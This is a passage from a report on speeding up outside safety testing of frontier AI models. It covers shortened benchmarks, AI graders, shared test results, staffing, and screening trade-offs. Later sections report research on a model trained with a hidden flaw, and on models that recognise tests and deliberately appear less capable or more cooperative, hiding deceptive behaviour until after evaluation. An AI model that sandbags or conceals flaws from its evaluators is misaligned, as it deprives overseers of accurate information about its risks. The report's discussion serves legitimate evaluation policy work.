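| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 100 questions instead of 14,000 | About 2% error |
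| AI agents' tasks | 2 to 3.5 times fewer | Ranking stays reliable |
| Tests that involve training a model | Almost none | No general method exists |

These figures come from the same article. The MMLU method, tinyBenchmarks, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then selects the questions that best predict the full score. If the 100 questions were a random sample and a model got half of them right, the standard error would be five percentage points.

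The savings are smallest for agent tests, which matter most for hacking and loss of control. The savings also don't apply to every step. For example, an eight-day test might involve three days of setup, one day of runs and four days of manual review. Cutting the number of tasks to a third would reduce the time for runs and review by two thirds but leave setup unchanged. The test would still take about 4.7 days, so it would be only 1.7 times as fast.

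### Automated testing

AI models can also take over some of the evaluators' work, such as grading answers. In PaperBench, the paper-replication benchmark, an AI judge grades each attempt. The judge costs about $830 per paper with the model o1 and $66 with o3-mini. OpenAI compared both with human graders, and the cheaper judge was almost as accurate, scoring 0.83 out of 1 against 0.84 for o1, although both made mistakes.

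One version of PaperBench cuts the cost from about $9,500 to about $4,200 by not running the agent's code, so it doesn't test whether the code produces the right results.

Searching for an unknown problem is harder to automate. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden flaw and asked AI agents to find it. A single agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Agents have probably improved at this since then, but newer models are probably also better at hiding problems.

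In the Hugging Face investigation in summer 2026, automation let a small team cover far more material, but people still had to check the conclusions, which limited how much the team could do. Mother Jones reports that the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings often left out key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand.

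### Recognising another evaluator's results

Governments could save work by accepting each other's test results. If British testers had already examined a model's hacking ability, American officials could use the result and spend their own time on biology. The two governments would need to agree on how to test, which version of the model to use, and how to share secret findings.

Such agreements can take a long time. The EU and the United States first agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the system for human medicines wasn't fully in place until 2019. AI testing has no agreed methods yet, so an agreement would probably cover only a few simple tests at first.

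Taylor suggests another approach, modelled on a US programme that has validated encryption products since 1995. Private laboratories test a product, and federal agencies can then rely on the result instead of testing it themselves. However, developers may change an AI model or its safeguards every few weeks, so a recognised test result would need an expiry date and a list of changes that require a new test.

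### Training and borrowing testers

Hiring can make a shortage worse at first, because experienced testers have to train the newcomers. Suppose four experienced testers take on four trainees, and each trainee uses a quarter of one tester's time for six months. Capacity falls from four testers to three. If the trainees then work at three quarters of an experienced tester's speed, capacity rises to the equivalent of seven experienced testers. Making up for the lost work takes two more months, so hiring increases the total work completed only after eight months.

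Borrowing staff from another organisation, known as secondment, is faster if they already have the right skills and security clearance. A developer's own safety researchers would be well qualified, but they couldn't credibly judge their employer, and rivals might not let them in. Government laboratories and universities are better sources. Accenture could retrain some of its consultants, although using Claude in an office is very different from testing it for dangerous abilities.

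| Step | Time before it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better connections to models | Days to weeks | Developers have to agree |
| Smaller tests and shared results | Weeks, if ready in advance | Small savings for agents |
| Seconded specialists | Weeks, with clearance | Few people qualify |
| Booked slots | A few months | Release dates slip |
| Regular reviews and embedded teams | Months | They occupy staff for long periods |
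| New testers | Eight months or more | Training takes experts' time |
| Staggered legal deadlines | A year or more | Lawmakers or regulators have to act |
| Mutual recognition | Years | No agreed standards |

The times are rough estimates, and most assume that developers cooperate.

### Do faster tests miss new dangers?

Shorter tests can be least reliable when a model is much better than its predecessors. The method that shortens agent tests keeps tasks on which past models succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. It therefore drops tasks that no model has completed, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. A model that had just learned to break into a well-defended network could look only slightly better than the last one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by always including some of the hardest tasks.

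Another weakness of reused tests is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, explains that some models change their answers to appear less capable or more cooperative. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could therefore seem harmless in a test and behave differently afterwards. Familiar tests are probably easier to recognise, especially if their questions have appeared in training data.

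Taylor supports public tests and responds that cryptographers publish their algorithms without making them less secure. But encryption still depends on a secret key. The closest equivalent in AI testing would be to publish the method and keep the questions secret. A model trained on published questions could pass without being any safer.

Shared tools can also make all the evaluators miss the same problem. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in 2.7 percent of cases. Now suppose they use the same tests, which have a 20 percent chance of being unable to reveal the flaw, and each evaluator's total chance of missing it is still 30 percent. All three will miss it in about 20 percent of cases, more than seven times as often.

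A shared supplier can also cause accidents at several developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to another ITPro report that misconfigurations at the testing company Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers' use of different models couldn't prevent these incidents.

One compromise is to use quick tests only to decide which models need a full one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments are particularly valuable for models close to a dangerous level of ability. Fully testing 20 models a year at four team-weeks each would take 80 team-weeks. Screening all 20 at half a team-week each, then fully testing the eight most worrying, would take 42. But if five of the 20 were dangerous and the screening test missed one in ten dangerous models, a dangerous model would go without a full test about once every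 two years.

Evaluators could use some of the 38 team-weeks saved to build new tests and to fully test a few models that passed the screening, which would show how often the screening fails. But if developers respond to faster tests by shortening testing windows, evaluators will have no more time to look for unfamiliar dangers than they have now.
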